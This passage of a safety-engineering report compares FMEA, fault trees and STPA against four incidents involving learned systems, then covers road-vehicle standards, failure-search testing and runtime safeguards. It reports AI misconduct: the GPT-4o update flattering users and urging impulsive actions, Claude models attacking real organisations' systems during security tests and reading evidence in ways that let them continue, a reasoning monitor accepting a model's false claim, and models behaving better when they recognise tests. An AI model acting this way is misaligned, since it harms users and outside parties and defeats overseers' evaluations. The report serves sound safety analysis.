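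The model first describes what could happen and who is at risk. It then rates how often the situation arises, how severe the harm would be, and how easily the people involved could avoid it. A fixed table in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctions, converts these three ratings into a safety level. The lowest level, QM, requires only ordinary quality management, and levels A to D are increasingly strict.

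The models were very good at naming the people at risk. Each ran with two kinds of prompt, and 16 of the 18 runs scored above 0.93 out of 1. The models were much worse at explaining how the malfunction would lead to harm in the particular situation, and their best score for this was 0.20. Another language model graded the answers by comparing them with the engineers' own, and its scores agreed closely with those of human experts on a sample.

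Few of the safety levels were reliable. The most accurate run matched the engineers' level in 53% of cases. The best macro-F1 score, which gives rare levels as much weight as common ones, was 0.261 out of 1. By comparison, two engineers who independently reviewed the cases agreed on about 90% of the annotations.

Among cases that the engineers had placed at levels A to C, the share that the models wrongly rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0% when the models were asked to write out their reasoning before answering. This error is dangerous because a design team that accepted those ratings would have left out safety requirements that the engineers considered necessary. The nine models included GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash, which have since had stronger successors, so newer models may do better.

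*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses language models for STPA. The model proposes the losses, the hazards and the control diagram. For every command in the diagram, the tool then creates a slot for each of the four types of unsafe control action, and the model must either fill it or explain why it doesn't apply. This prevents the model from skipping a slot, but not from leaving a command out of the diagram.

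The tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system when run with models from five vendors. The measured agreement between models depended heavily on how Tetteh and colleagues compared their lists. An early version of the comparison matched entries by their labels, so it reported total disagreement when two models used different names for the same controller. A later version compared the words in each entry. A further check compared meanings and raised the measured agreement by another 43 to 61 percentage points on most kinds of entry. For example, "detector misses pedestrian" and "camera network overlooks person" have no words in common, but an engineer would treat them as the same entry.

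The choice of model mattered too. Tetteh and colleagues had the tool analyse its own design and checked whether the results covered 29 safety principles, such as keeping a record of every request to the model. A strong pair of models covered 26 and a weaker pair covered 15. In an early trial, stronger written principles in the prompt seemed to sharply increase coverage of hazards specific to AI tools. When the researchers repeated the trial with fixed settings, the increase disappeared and the version with no principles covered the most.

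These scores measure agreement with engineers, with other models or with a list of principles, not whether a model can predict a real failure. The turbine test would be a natural way to measure that, but a language model may well have been trained on the transcript that explains the answer, which has been public for years. A fair test would need an unpublished incident.

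## Four failures of learned systems checked against the methods

The turbine test was convincing because the two analysts did not know what had gone wrong. Analysts would already know about the famous failures of learned systems, so judging the methods on those failures requires a rule against hindsight.

### A rule against hindsight

A method gets credit only for what an analyst using it would have listed from information available before the event. This information includes the design, test records, the developer's operating experience and earlier accidents elsewhere, but not the investigation's findings. For example, an analyst in 2017 could have known that people cross roads away from crosswalks, but not how a particular car's software would classify a woman pushing a bicycle.

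An entry is "likely" if a routine step of the method leads to the failure. It is "possible" if the method can include the failure but somebody would have to think of it unprompted. It is "unlikely" if the method cannot include the failure, or if nobody had the necessary information. Each entry counts only at the level it reaches.

These grades and all the statements below about what a method would have listed are the author's judgements. They assume a competent team with full access to the design. Doubtful entries get the lower grade because an entry looks more obvious to someone who knows the outcome. The four cases were serious and unusually well documented, so they are not a fair sample and cannot show how often a method succeeds.

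### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's own self-driving software, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h when its sensors first detected the woman, about 107 metres away and 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian.

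| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
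| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its past positions and a typical goal for its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. But it discarded the past positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking across the road as a new, stationary object. The goals for pedestrians away from a crosswalk also did not include crossing the road.

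The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, when stopping would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such emergencies while it checked for a false alarm or the human operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the permitted braking still could not prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, had looked up about a second before the impact. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

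A rough calculation shows how much the discarded positions mattered. If the software had predicted the collision 2.5 seconds ahead, the car would have had about 48 metres to stop, which requires braking at about 5 m/s², within the software's limit of 7 m/s². At 1.2 seconds, the car had about 22 metres left and would have needed to brake at about 8.5 m/s², above that limit, even if the brakes had reached full strength instantly.

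Uber's self-driving group had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan, and the NTSB judged its risk assessment procedures inadequate. But the group did know about jaywalkers, and it trained its operators to watch for them. The operators routinely encountered them, and the group's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

All three methods would have listed the car's failure to brake in time for a person crossing the road as the hazardous output. They could also have listed crossing away from a crosswalk as a triggering condition, but only if someone on the team had thought of this possibility, which the operators already knew about. None would have identified an internal cause for the changing classifications, and the NTSB does not give one either.

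The methods differ more in what they would have revealed about the rest of the system. An FMEA team using the car industry's list of ways a function can fail would have come to "intermittent" and could have written a row for a classification that keeps changing. Tracing its effect would have led the team to the rule about discarding past positions. But as with Qantas flight 72, an analyst could easily have stopped too soon and written that the next reading would correct the mistake.

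A fault tree would have shown how little protection was left. Under the top event "car hits a pedestrian", an AND gate would originally have joined three events: Uber's software does not brake, Volvo's own emergency brake does not brake, and the operators do not brake. Uber had disabled Volvo's system whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In later simulations that assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement. Uber had also reduced the number of operators from two to one about five months before the crash. And when an emergency called for hard braking, its software did not brake for the first second. During that second, a single event, the operator not watching the road, was enough to satisfy the AND gate. Uber had evidence that operators looked away, because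 it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, although it seldom checked.

STPA leads most directly to the one-second delay, because the analyst checks every command for wrong timing. Its prompts about missing feedback would then have led the analyst to the missing alert. Uber relied on the operator to take over exactly when the software held back, but the operator had no way of knowing when that was.

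Most of this was an interaction failure. The software discarded past positions and delayed braking as its developers intended, and Uber relied on one person to make up for both. The changing classifications may have come from a distributed fault, but the NTSB's account does not establish that. Uber later simulated the crash with newer software that kept past positions and allowed for jaywalkers. This version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. But it also classified the woman correctly, so the simulation does not show whether changing the rules alone would have saved her.

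### The Cruise taxi in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi started braking a quarter of a second before it hit her, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

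Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis from the engineering consultancy Exponent, and filed both with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). Exponent found that the taxi's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The software used the last tracked positions of nearby objects to work out which side had been hit. The woman's tracked position was wrong because she was so low and so close to the front of the taxi that its lidars, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg.

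A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. After a side impact, the taxi was supposed to stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map showed the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so it kept looking for a place to stop. One of its side cameras had the woman's legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

A safeguard against malfunctions finally stopped the taxi. One rear wheel was turning differently from the others, and the software responded as it would to a fault. Without this safeguard, the taxi might have dragged her for up to 30 metres, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

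Neither commissioned report covers Cruise's safety processes, so they do not show which hazard analyses the company had done. Cruise had clearly considered malfunctions, since it had defined five levels of degraded operation and a response to each. But Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. Koopman concludes that developers must also account for what ISO 21448 calls functional insufficiencies.

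Koopman quotes Cruise staff who thought it unrealistic to expect the taxi to track a pedestrian through such an impact, and who used the phrase "insane hypothetical". An analyst could hardly have predicted this sequence, but didn't need to in order to predict the dragging, because a taxi that hits someone head-on can end up with that person underneath, however they came to be in its path.

FMEA does well here because the collision software had only four possible outputs: front, rear, left and right. Each can be mistaken for any of the other three, which makes 12 rows, few enough for a team to write them all. One row would be "frontal impact reported as a left-side impact", with the effect that the taxi drives on with a person in front of it or underneath. A team that knew where the lidars were mounted could also have worked out that the sensors might miss someone lying close to the bumper,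 but FMEA would not have prompted the team to check.

The usefulness of a fault tree depends on its top event. If the top event is "taxi hits a pedestrian", the tree ends at the impact and leaves out the dragging. If it is "taxi moves with a person underneath", an AND gate joins the person's position, the misjudged impact and the taxi's search for another place to stop. The search has an OR gate beneath it, because the taxi might search if it is in an inner lane or if its map is wrong. The map error mattered that night only because the taxi was already in the right lane.

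In STPA, the analyst asks when giving the command to pull over would be dangerous. One fairly obvious answer is when a person is under the taxi. The analyst then asks how the software would know that, and in this case the feedback was too slow. Cruise's remote staff had video and sound from the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman recommends a short wait for remote assistance after any collision. He also suggests that Cruise may have favoured moving quickly because the public had criticised its taxis for blocking traffic.

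In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA quotes Cruise's description of the problem, which includes a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the vehicle's path. This is a precise triggering condition, but no method gets credit for it under the rule against hindsight. Cruise also said that the updated software would have kept the taxi stationary.

The dragging was mainly an interaction failure between a wrong position, a wrong map and a pull-over rule that worked as designed. Exponent found that the software's trouble classifying the woman as a pedestrian did not contribute to the dragging, because after a collision Cruise treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person. The failure to track her legs may have been a distributed fault in the taxi's perception software, but Cruise blacked out most of the technical detail about it.

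Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided the first impact with the woman only by starting to brake at the moment she landed in its lane, and thought that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman puts more weight on what happened earlier. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the taxi's predicted paths for them showed them colliding. The taxi checked both paths against its own route but not against each other. An analyst could have found that gap in the design without examining the neural network that made the predictions.

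### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT was using. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please people by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

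According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial but together may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI also acknowledged, in a statement quoted on its user forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. Such feedback includes the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give to individual replies.

An invented example shows how good changes can combine badly. Someone asks ChatGPT about a plan to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant. In training, a candid reply scores 3 points more than a flattering one. One change takes user ratings into account, which gives the flattering reply 2 extra points. Another rewards a warmer tone, which gives it 2 more. The candid reply still wins by 1 point if only one change is made, but with both changes the flattering reply wins by 1 point and training pushes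 the model towards flattery.

According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI learned that it should test for behaviour and personality problems as it would for any other safety risk. This suggests that OpenAI had not treated sycophancy that way before.

An FMEA could have listed the hazardous output quite easily, because OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be supportive and "excessive" is a standard failure mode for a function. A process FMEA might also have identified the use of ratings as a risk, since it was well known in 2025 that people reward flattery. But it would probably have missed the combined effect of the changes, because each change would have had its own row.

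A fault tree can represent combinations, but its basic events are usually failures, and nobody would have thought of a beneficial change as a failure. The analyst would also have had to choose sycophancy as the top event, a much less obvious choice than a car hitting a pedestrian.

STPA is more useful if the diagram includes the developers. Their decision to release an update is then a control action, and user ratings are part of their feedback. Analysts following the prompts would check whether feedback could be late or missing. A rating arrives within seconds of a reply, but the harm from encouraging a bad investment may take months to appear, and OpenAI may never learn of it. The developers could therefore receive excellent ratings and wrongly conclude that the model was serving people well. However, Qi and colleagues found that STPA studies rarely model development, so most teams would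 probably have left the developers out of the diagram.

Testing for this kind of interaction is easier than testing combinations of neurons. Ten proposed changes can form 1,024 combinations, but the developer only has to test the one it is about to release. Knowing what to measure is harder. OpenAI would have known what to measure from an entry such as "endorses a harmful plan to please the user", so naming the hazardous output would have helped more here than in the two car accidents.

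The way the changes combined was an interaction failure in the development process. The resulting tendency to flatter was probably a distributed fault in the model, like emergent misalignment, although OpenAI's published explanation covers training and not particular weights. Willison (2025), a software developer, compares that explanation to a good postmortem of a service outage. After an outage, engineers can often replace the part that broke, but OpenAI restored an earlier version of the whole model, which did not require knowing which weights caused the flattery.

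### Anthropic's models on the real internet

Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) that Claude models had entered the real computer systems of three organisations during security tests. Each test required a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. None of the instructions specified which systems were part of the exercise.

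In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and changed its explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It had first regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of a simulation. It then concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote.

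Anthropic examined three of the incidents closely. It reran the models from various points in the record, sometimes after changing the evidence given to them.

| Model | Stated view of its surroundings | Response to contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulation | Clearer signs of reality hardly changed its actions, and only unambiguous evidence stopped it |
| Internal research model | A replica of the whole internet | It stopped when it recognised its mistake, but continued in most reruns |
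| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | It attacked much less often when there were signs that nobody had authorised the attack |

STPA's vocabulary helps distinguish these cases. Opus 4.7 had a wrong process model, since it identified the company as real but wrongly treated it as a permitted target. Correcting that error made it much safer. With Mythos 5, better information made little difference, which points to the control algorithm, so correcting the instructions would not have been enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

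Anthropic had seen milder forms of this behaviour before, so the hazardous output was foreseeable. But its tests before release did not show how severe the problem was. It had never tried a security exercise that had no intended solution within its limits and that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

A process FMEA of the test set-up would very likely have listed "network connection left open" as a failure mode, with checking the connection before each run as the remedy. This is an ordinary failure in an ordinary part, and Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

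A fault tree would have shown that, as in Tempe, an AND gate that appeared to offer several layers of protection depended mostly on one, in this case isolation. For a model to enter an outsider's system, the connection must be open, the model must attack the wrong target, and nothing must block the attack. But Anthropic had instructed the models to attack and, as is standard in such tests, had switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks that its released models have.

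A monitor would have helped only if it did not make the same mistake as the model. Anthropic later tested its monitors on the incidents and found that a new kind, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

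STPA would probably have exposed another shared cause. The misconfiguration gave the models access to real systems and also made their instructions false, a double effect like that of the false sensor reading on the 737 MAX. STPA analysts routinely ask what would happen if a model's information about its surroundings were wrong, and a natural case to consider is a model that is told it is in a simulation while it is connected to the internet.

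The false instructions and the open connection were an interaction failure involving more than one organisation. The testing environment came from an outside partner, and TechSpot reports a misunderstanding between Anthropic and another party. The biased reasoning and recklessness lay within the models and were probably distributed faults. None of the three methods would have revealed their internal cause. Anthropic had full access to the models and their training but could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. It found examples in training records, but they did not become more common as training went on.

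### The cases side by side

All the grades in this table are the author's judgements. The last row for each case concerns the interaction failure around the learned component.

| Case | What an analyst would have had to list | FMEA | Fault tree | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Uber, 2018** | Output: no timely braking for a person crossing | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| | Condition: person pushing a bicycle away from a crosswalk | Possible | Possible | Possible |
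| | Internal cause: why the classification kept changing | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| | Interaction: braking delayed without an alert to the operator | Possible | Possible | Likely |
| **Cruise, 2023** | Output: frontal impact taken for a side impact | Likely | Possible | Possible |
| | Condition: person low on the ground, mostly hidden from the lidars | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| | Internal cause: why the software did not track the visible legs | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
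| | Interaction: taxi pulls over before remote staff can intervene | Possible | Possible | Likely |
| **GPT-4o, 2025** | Output: model endorses harmful ideas to please the user | Likely | Possible | Likely |
| | Condition: conversations involving doubt, anger or impulsive plans | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| | Internal cause: training that relied too much on short-term feedback | Possible | Possible | Possible |
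| | Interaction: beneficial changes that combine badly | Unlikely | Possible | Possible |
| **Anthropic, 2026** | Output: model enters an outsider's system | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| | Condition: mixed signs of reality and no solution within the exercise | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| | Internal cause: why evidence of reality did not stop the model | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| | Interaction: one error opens the connection and makes the instructions false | Possible | Possible | Likely |

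## Finding failures by testing, and limiting those not found

With any of the three methods, Uber's engineers would have learned that its car might not brake for someone crossing the road, but not which people the software would misjudge. Engineers find most triggering conditions by running the system, in simulation or on the road, and they add safeguards against the ones they never find. They need to do hazard analysis first, because they can't test for failures without defining them or build a safeguard without knowing which outputs it should block.

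### What the road-vehicle standards ask for

ISO 26262 assumes that a function is safe as long as it works as intended, so hazards without a malfunction fall to ISO 21448. A draft of ISO 21448, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), gives the example of a function that cannot correctly perceive its surroundings, and explicitly includes functions that use machine learning. The standard sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For the emergency brake, the four groups might look like this:

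| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Person standing in daylight, whom the detector reliably finds | Person in reflective strips at night, after track tests have revealed the problem |
| **Unknown** | Person carrying a ladder, whom nobody has tested but the detector would find | Person crouching to tie a shoelace, before anyone has tested this |

In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's account, developers look for triggering conditions, estimate how likely the resulting hazards are, and change the system if the risk is too high. They then test the system in known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. After release, they watch for new problems and feed them back into the analysis.

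This works well if a few conditions cause most of the failures. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of the unknown scenarios may be too expensive if there are very many rare ones. Suppose 100,000 conditions each cause one failure per 10 billion kilometres. Together they cause one failure every 100,000 kilometres, and a developer who finds and fixes 1,000 of these conditions removes only 1% of the failures.

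ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adds guidance for AI components. It leaves hazard analysis to the older standards, which work at the level of the whole vehicle, while its own safety analysis concerns the AI system. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives this safety analysis three aims: to detect errors that could violate the safety requirements, analyse their causes, and support measures against them. The methods it lists include FMEA, fault trees, STPA and HAZOP.

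According to Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, the standard requires developers to analyse the AI system's outputs, but to analyse its architectural elements only "where reasonably practicable".

Hawkins works through the example of a network that detects stop signs. Analysts of the whole vehicle first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. They combine this with the number of signs the car will meet, the camera's frame rate and the braking distance. The resulting requirement is that the network detect stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. A network could meet this requirement while missing one sign in 20 completely. The requirement would also need to limit consecutive misses, as SMIRK's rule about runs of five images does.

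If the vehicle-level analysis overlooks a hazard, the AI component may get no safety requirement. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a driver-assistance function that steers by itself on motorways. Their analysis of malfunctions required only ordinary quality management, since the driver remains responsible for the car. But the software might mistake a road beside a motorway for the motorway and offer to steer there, and a driver who accepted could crash. They identified this hazard through an ISO 21448 analysis and concluded that the risk needed further assessment.

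*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but can ask the driver to take over. Adoption of the standard is also at an early stage. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026), in *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, interviewed industry professionals and found that some knew the standard, but their organisations mostly had no formal process for conforming to it.

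### Searching for failures in driving simulation

Random testing wastes most of its tests on situations the system handles easily. Search programs instead use the result of each test to choose the next. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tested the self-driving software Autoware Mini on a case much like the emergency brake, in which a pedestrian crosses the road in front of the car. The search program varied the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian started to cross. It kept the scenarios that came closest to a collision, combined and altered them, and tested the results. A scenario counted as a failure if the car got too close to the pedestrian while still moving.

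A detailed simulator is slow, so SimFusion also uses a simpler one. It runs a scenario in the simpler simulator only if it predicts that both would give the same verdict. These are the averages from six three-hour runs of each approach, counting only failures that the detailed simulator confirmed:

| Approach | Scenarios tested | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator only | 663 | 17 |
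| Detailed simulator only | 360 | 76 |
| SimFusion | 410 | 247 |

The simple simulator did badly in part because it gives the software the true positions of obstacles, so the software cannot fail to detect them. SimFusion partly shares this weakness. When Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of the scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 20% failed.

Many of the 247 failures are also alike. Sorokin and colleagues grouped the failures from all approaches into clusters. SimFusion's failures covered 94% of the clusters, compared with 60% for the detailed simulator alone, but they were spread much less evenly among them. The clusters contain only failures that at least one approach found, so 94% is not the share of all possible kinds of failure. The search also varied only three numbers, and the pedestrians differed only in speed and timing, so it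 could not have shown whether clothing or posture matters.

*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) describes a program that looks for near misses in simulations that ended safely. The program cuts out a few seconds around each near miss, then changes the nearest vehicle's steering or replaces that vehicle with another model. In 34,416 simulations, it exposed 38% more failures than an existing failure predictor and 129% more than choosing moments at random. It looks only for collisions, so it would not report a car that drags someone after the impact unless a tester first added dragging to the definition of failure.

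### Searching for failures in language models

For language models, the search is through possible conversations. In a typical automated audit, one model plays the user, the model under test replies, and a third model judges how strongly each reply shows some unwanted behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1. Jao and Lampinen (2026), in *Value Probes*, made such audits more effective by predicting which conversations were heading for trouble. They gave each turn of a recorded conversation the value

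V = r + 0.9 × (V of the next turn)

where r is the judge's score for that turn. If three replies score 0, 0 and 1, their values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so the harmless early turns get credit for what they led to. Jao and Lampinen then fitted a probe, a simple weighted sum of the model's activations, to predict these values.

The program keeps four conversations going and tries two new user messages in each. This produces eight conversations, and the program keeps the four that the probe rates highest. A 12-turn audit takes 96 replies from the model under test. Across 18 behaviours and three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, the highest score in each audit was on average about 50% higher than in standard audits that used the same amount of text. Keeping four conversations at random also beat the standard audits, so part of the gain comes from exploring several conversations at once.

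The 18 behaviours, which include blackmail and flattery, came from an existing list. The search finds conversations that trigger these behaviours, the task FMEA and STPA are worst at, but it does not find behaviours outside the list.

The results also depend on how the audit is set up. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the behavior an automated auditor brings out can depend on the context it is given. *CART* (2026), another adaptive search, found more failures than a fixed set of tests for every model that had a baseline for comparison, but it adds that its results do not estimate how often failures occur in real use. Likewise, SimFusion's 247 failures in 410 scenarios do not mean that the software fails 60% of the time in real use, because the search was designed to find failures.

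### Estimating what remains

To estimate a failure rate, testers need cases that resemble ordinary use. Suppose the system fails with probability p in each test, and the tests are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A detector that finds all 3,000 pedestrians in a test probably misses no more than one in 1,000. Showing that it misses no more than one in a million would take 3 million pedestrians without a miss. AECL assigned one of the Therac-25's computer errors a probability of 10⁻¹¹, which would have taken 300 billion trials without that error to show.

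The number of independent tests is often much smaller than the number of images. At ten images a second, 3,000 images are five minutes of video, which might show only a dozen people. The bound is also weaker for any subgroup. If 60 of the 3,000 pedestrians were crouching, the upper bound for crouching pedestrians is 3/60, or 5%.

The bound limits how often failures happen, but not how many kinds of failure are still undiscovered. The Good–Turing estimate addresses this. It comes from the statistics of sampling species, and *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) gives it as

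chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) ÷ (total observations)

Suppose testers have recorded 200 missed pedestrians and sorted them by triggering condition into 30 kinds, 12 of which occurred only once. The chance that the next miss will be of a new kind is then about 12/200, or 6%. If the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000, it will miss about six in 100,000 because of a condition not yet on the list. When there are very many rare conditions, almost every recorded failure is the only one of its kind, and the estimate is close to 100%. An estimate that high means that fixing failures one by one will not achieve much.

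With 200 failures, the estimate is rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states a guarantee for N independent observations. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/N)

For N = 200 and 95% confidence, this is about 0.36, so the true chance could be as high as 42%. For N = 10,000, it is about 0.05, but few developers will have recorded that many failures of a safety-critical system. The formula covers the worst case, and the error is usually smaller.

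The estimate also depends on how the testers sort misses into kinds. If they put all 200 misses under "pedestrian not detected", no kind occurs exactly once and the estimate is zero. If they count every combination of clothing, posture, lighting and background as a separate kind, nearly all the misses are unique and the estimate approaches 100%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good–Turing to machine learning, treats the choice of categories as a key step. The categories should separate conditions that need different remedies, and analysts have to decide which conditions those are.

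### When testing differs from use

Both estimates assume that the tests have the same mix of situations as real use. Suppose all 3,000 pedestrians in the tests appeared in daylight, but one in five pedestrians the car meets in real use will appear at night. The tests put an upper limit of about 0.1% on the miss rate in daylight but provide no information about the rate at night, so the overall rate could be as high as about 20%. The Good–Turing estimate of a 6% chance of a new kind of miss also excludes kinds that occur only in the dark.

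A language model may recognise a test and behave better, so tests can differ from use even when the prompts are realistic. *Audit tools of the trade* cites a 2025 paper titled "Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated". Suppose a model misbehaves in one in 100 real conversations, but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. It will misbehave in about one in 1,000 tests, so the measured rate will be a tenth of the real rate. If it recognises every test, 3,000 tests will show no misbehaviour and give a bound of 0.1%, and more tests will lower the bound further, however often the model misbehaves in use.

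Developers can reduce the problem by testing on records of real use or by releasing a system gradually. They can also change details that might distinguish a test from real use and see whether the system's behaviour changes. None of these methods lets them calculate how much of the difference remains.

### Safeguards that need no list of causes

A safeguard can protect against conditions that nobody has found if it checks the output instead of the cause. The Therac-20's protective circuits worked this way, and AECL added similar interlocks to the Therac-25 after the accidents. The program designed to keep the neural network pilot away from the lead aircraft is another example. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a general version, a monitor that checks a running AI component against explicit limits and logs the results. Engineers derive the limits from the system's safety goals, so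 the monitor covers only the hazards they have identified.

For the emergency brake, one such limit could be that the car never goes too fast to stop before the nearest object that the radar tracks in its path. If v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act, a the deceleration and d the distance to the object, the rule is

vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d

With a delay of half a second and braking at 7 m/s², the car may travel at up to 49 km/h when the object is 20 metres away, and 32 km/h at 10 metres. The rule applies whether or not the object is a person, so it protects someone crouching as well as someone standing, provided the radar tracks them. It also makes the car slow down for harmless metal on the road, which the designers included the detector partly to avoid. With a safeguard this simple, they have to accept more ghost braking or apply it only where pedestrians are common.

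Other safeguards check the input or the network's confidence, and how well they work depends more on the cause of the failure. In Hawkins' example, a program can reject images that are too dark or noisy before they reach the network, but a sharp, well-lit picture of a person in an unusual posture would pass this check. Abbaspour and colleagues propose that the car alert the driver and slow down whenever its confidence that it is on a suitable road drops below 0.80. This does not help when the software is wrong but its confidence stays above that threshold.

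Open-ended text has no comparable limit. "You can stop taking the tablets now" may be correct for someone who has finished a course of antibiotics and dangerous for someone with epilepsy. A rule based only on the words cannot distinguish the two cases. Developers therefore often use a second language model as a filter, but it has its own triggering conditions and may accept the same mistakes as the model it checks. The car industry has the same difficulty. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on aligning AI with human values, and judges the existing solutions incomplete for language models in vehicles.

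Developers can still limit what the text can cause. A company can prevent an agent from deleting files, cap the amount it can spend, or require a person to approve certain actions. A simple program can check physical or digital actions like these, whatever led the model to attempt them. These limits don't protect the person with epilepsy, because the harm comes from reading the reply.

### Features as parts to list

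Interpretability research might eventually give hazard analysts an inventory of a network's internal parts. A team doing an FMEA of a newly trained model could start by comparing the model's activations before and after the training and ranking its features by how much they changed. For each of the top features, the team would read the texts that activate it, strengthen it artificially, and record what the model does. For a feature that represents villainous speech, the failure mode would be "becomes stronger" and the effect would be "gives harmful advice on unrelated subjects".

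The ranking is essential because spending one minute on each of the 2.1 million features in OpenAI's study of GPT-4o would take 35,000 hours, or about 17 years of full-time work. At the same pace, reading about the top 100, which included the toxic persona feature, would take less than two hours. Since that feature became more active before the model's answers showed any misalignment, such a comparison can sometimes give a warning that output tests do not.

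Jao and Lampinen's probes give a shorter-term warning by using a model's activations to predict a certain behaviour before it appears in a conversation. The researchers could also fit the probes using conversations with a smaller model, so a developer can prepare them before auditing a new model. But each probe predicts only a behaviour that somebody has already named.

A fairer trial would resemble the turbine test. Jao and Lampinen mention auditing games, in which researchers give a model a hidden objective so that they know what the auditors should find. Researchers could give a team only a ranked list of changed features and ask it to write down what the model might do wrong before anyone tests the outputs. The number of correct entries would measure how much the inventory adds, although an objective added on purpose may be easier to find than a fault that arose by accident.

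Even a complete inventory of what a network represents would omit the features it never learned. The pedestrian detector may miss a crouching person because it never learned a feature for that posture, and the analyst would probably notice the absence only after thinking of crouching people. Comparing the model before and after training would not help either if it lacked that feature both times.
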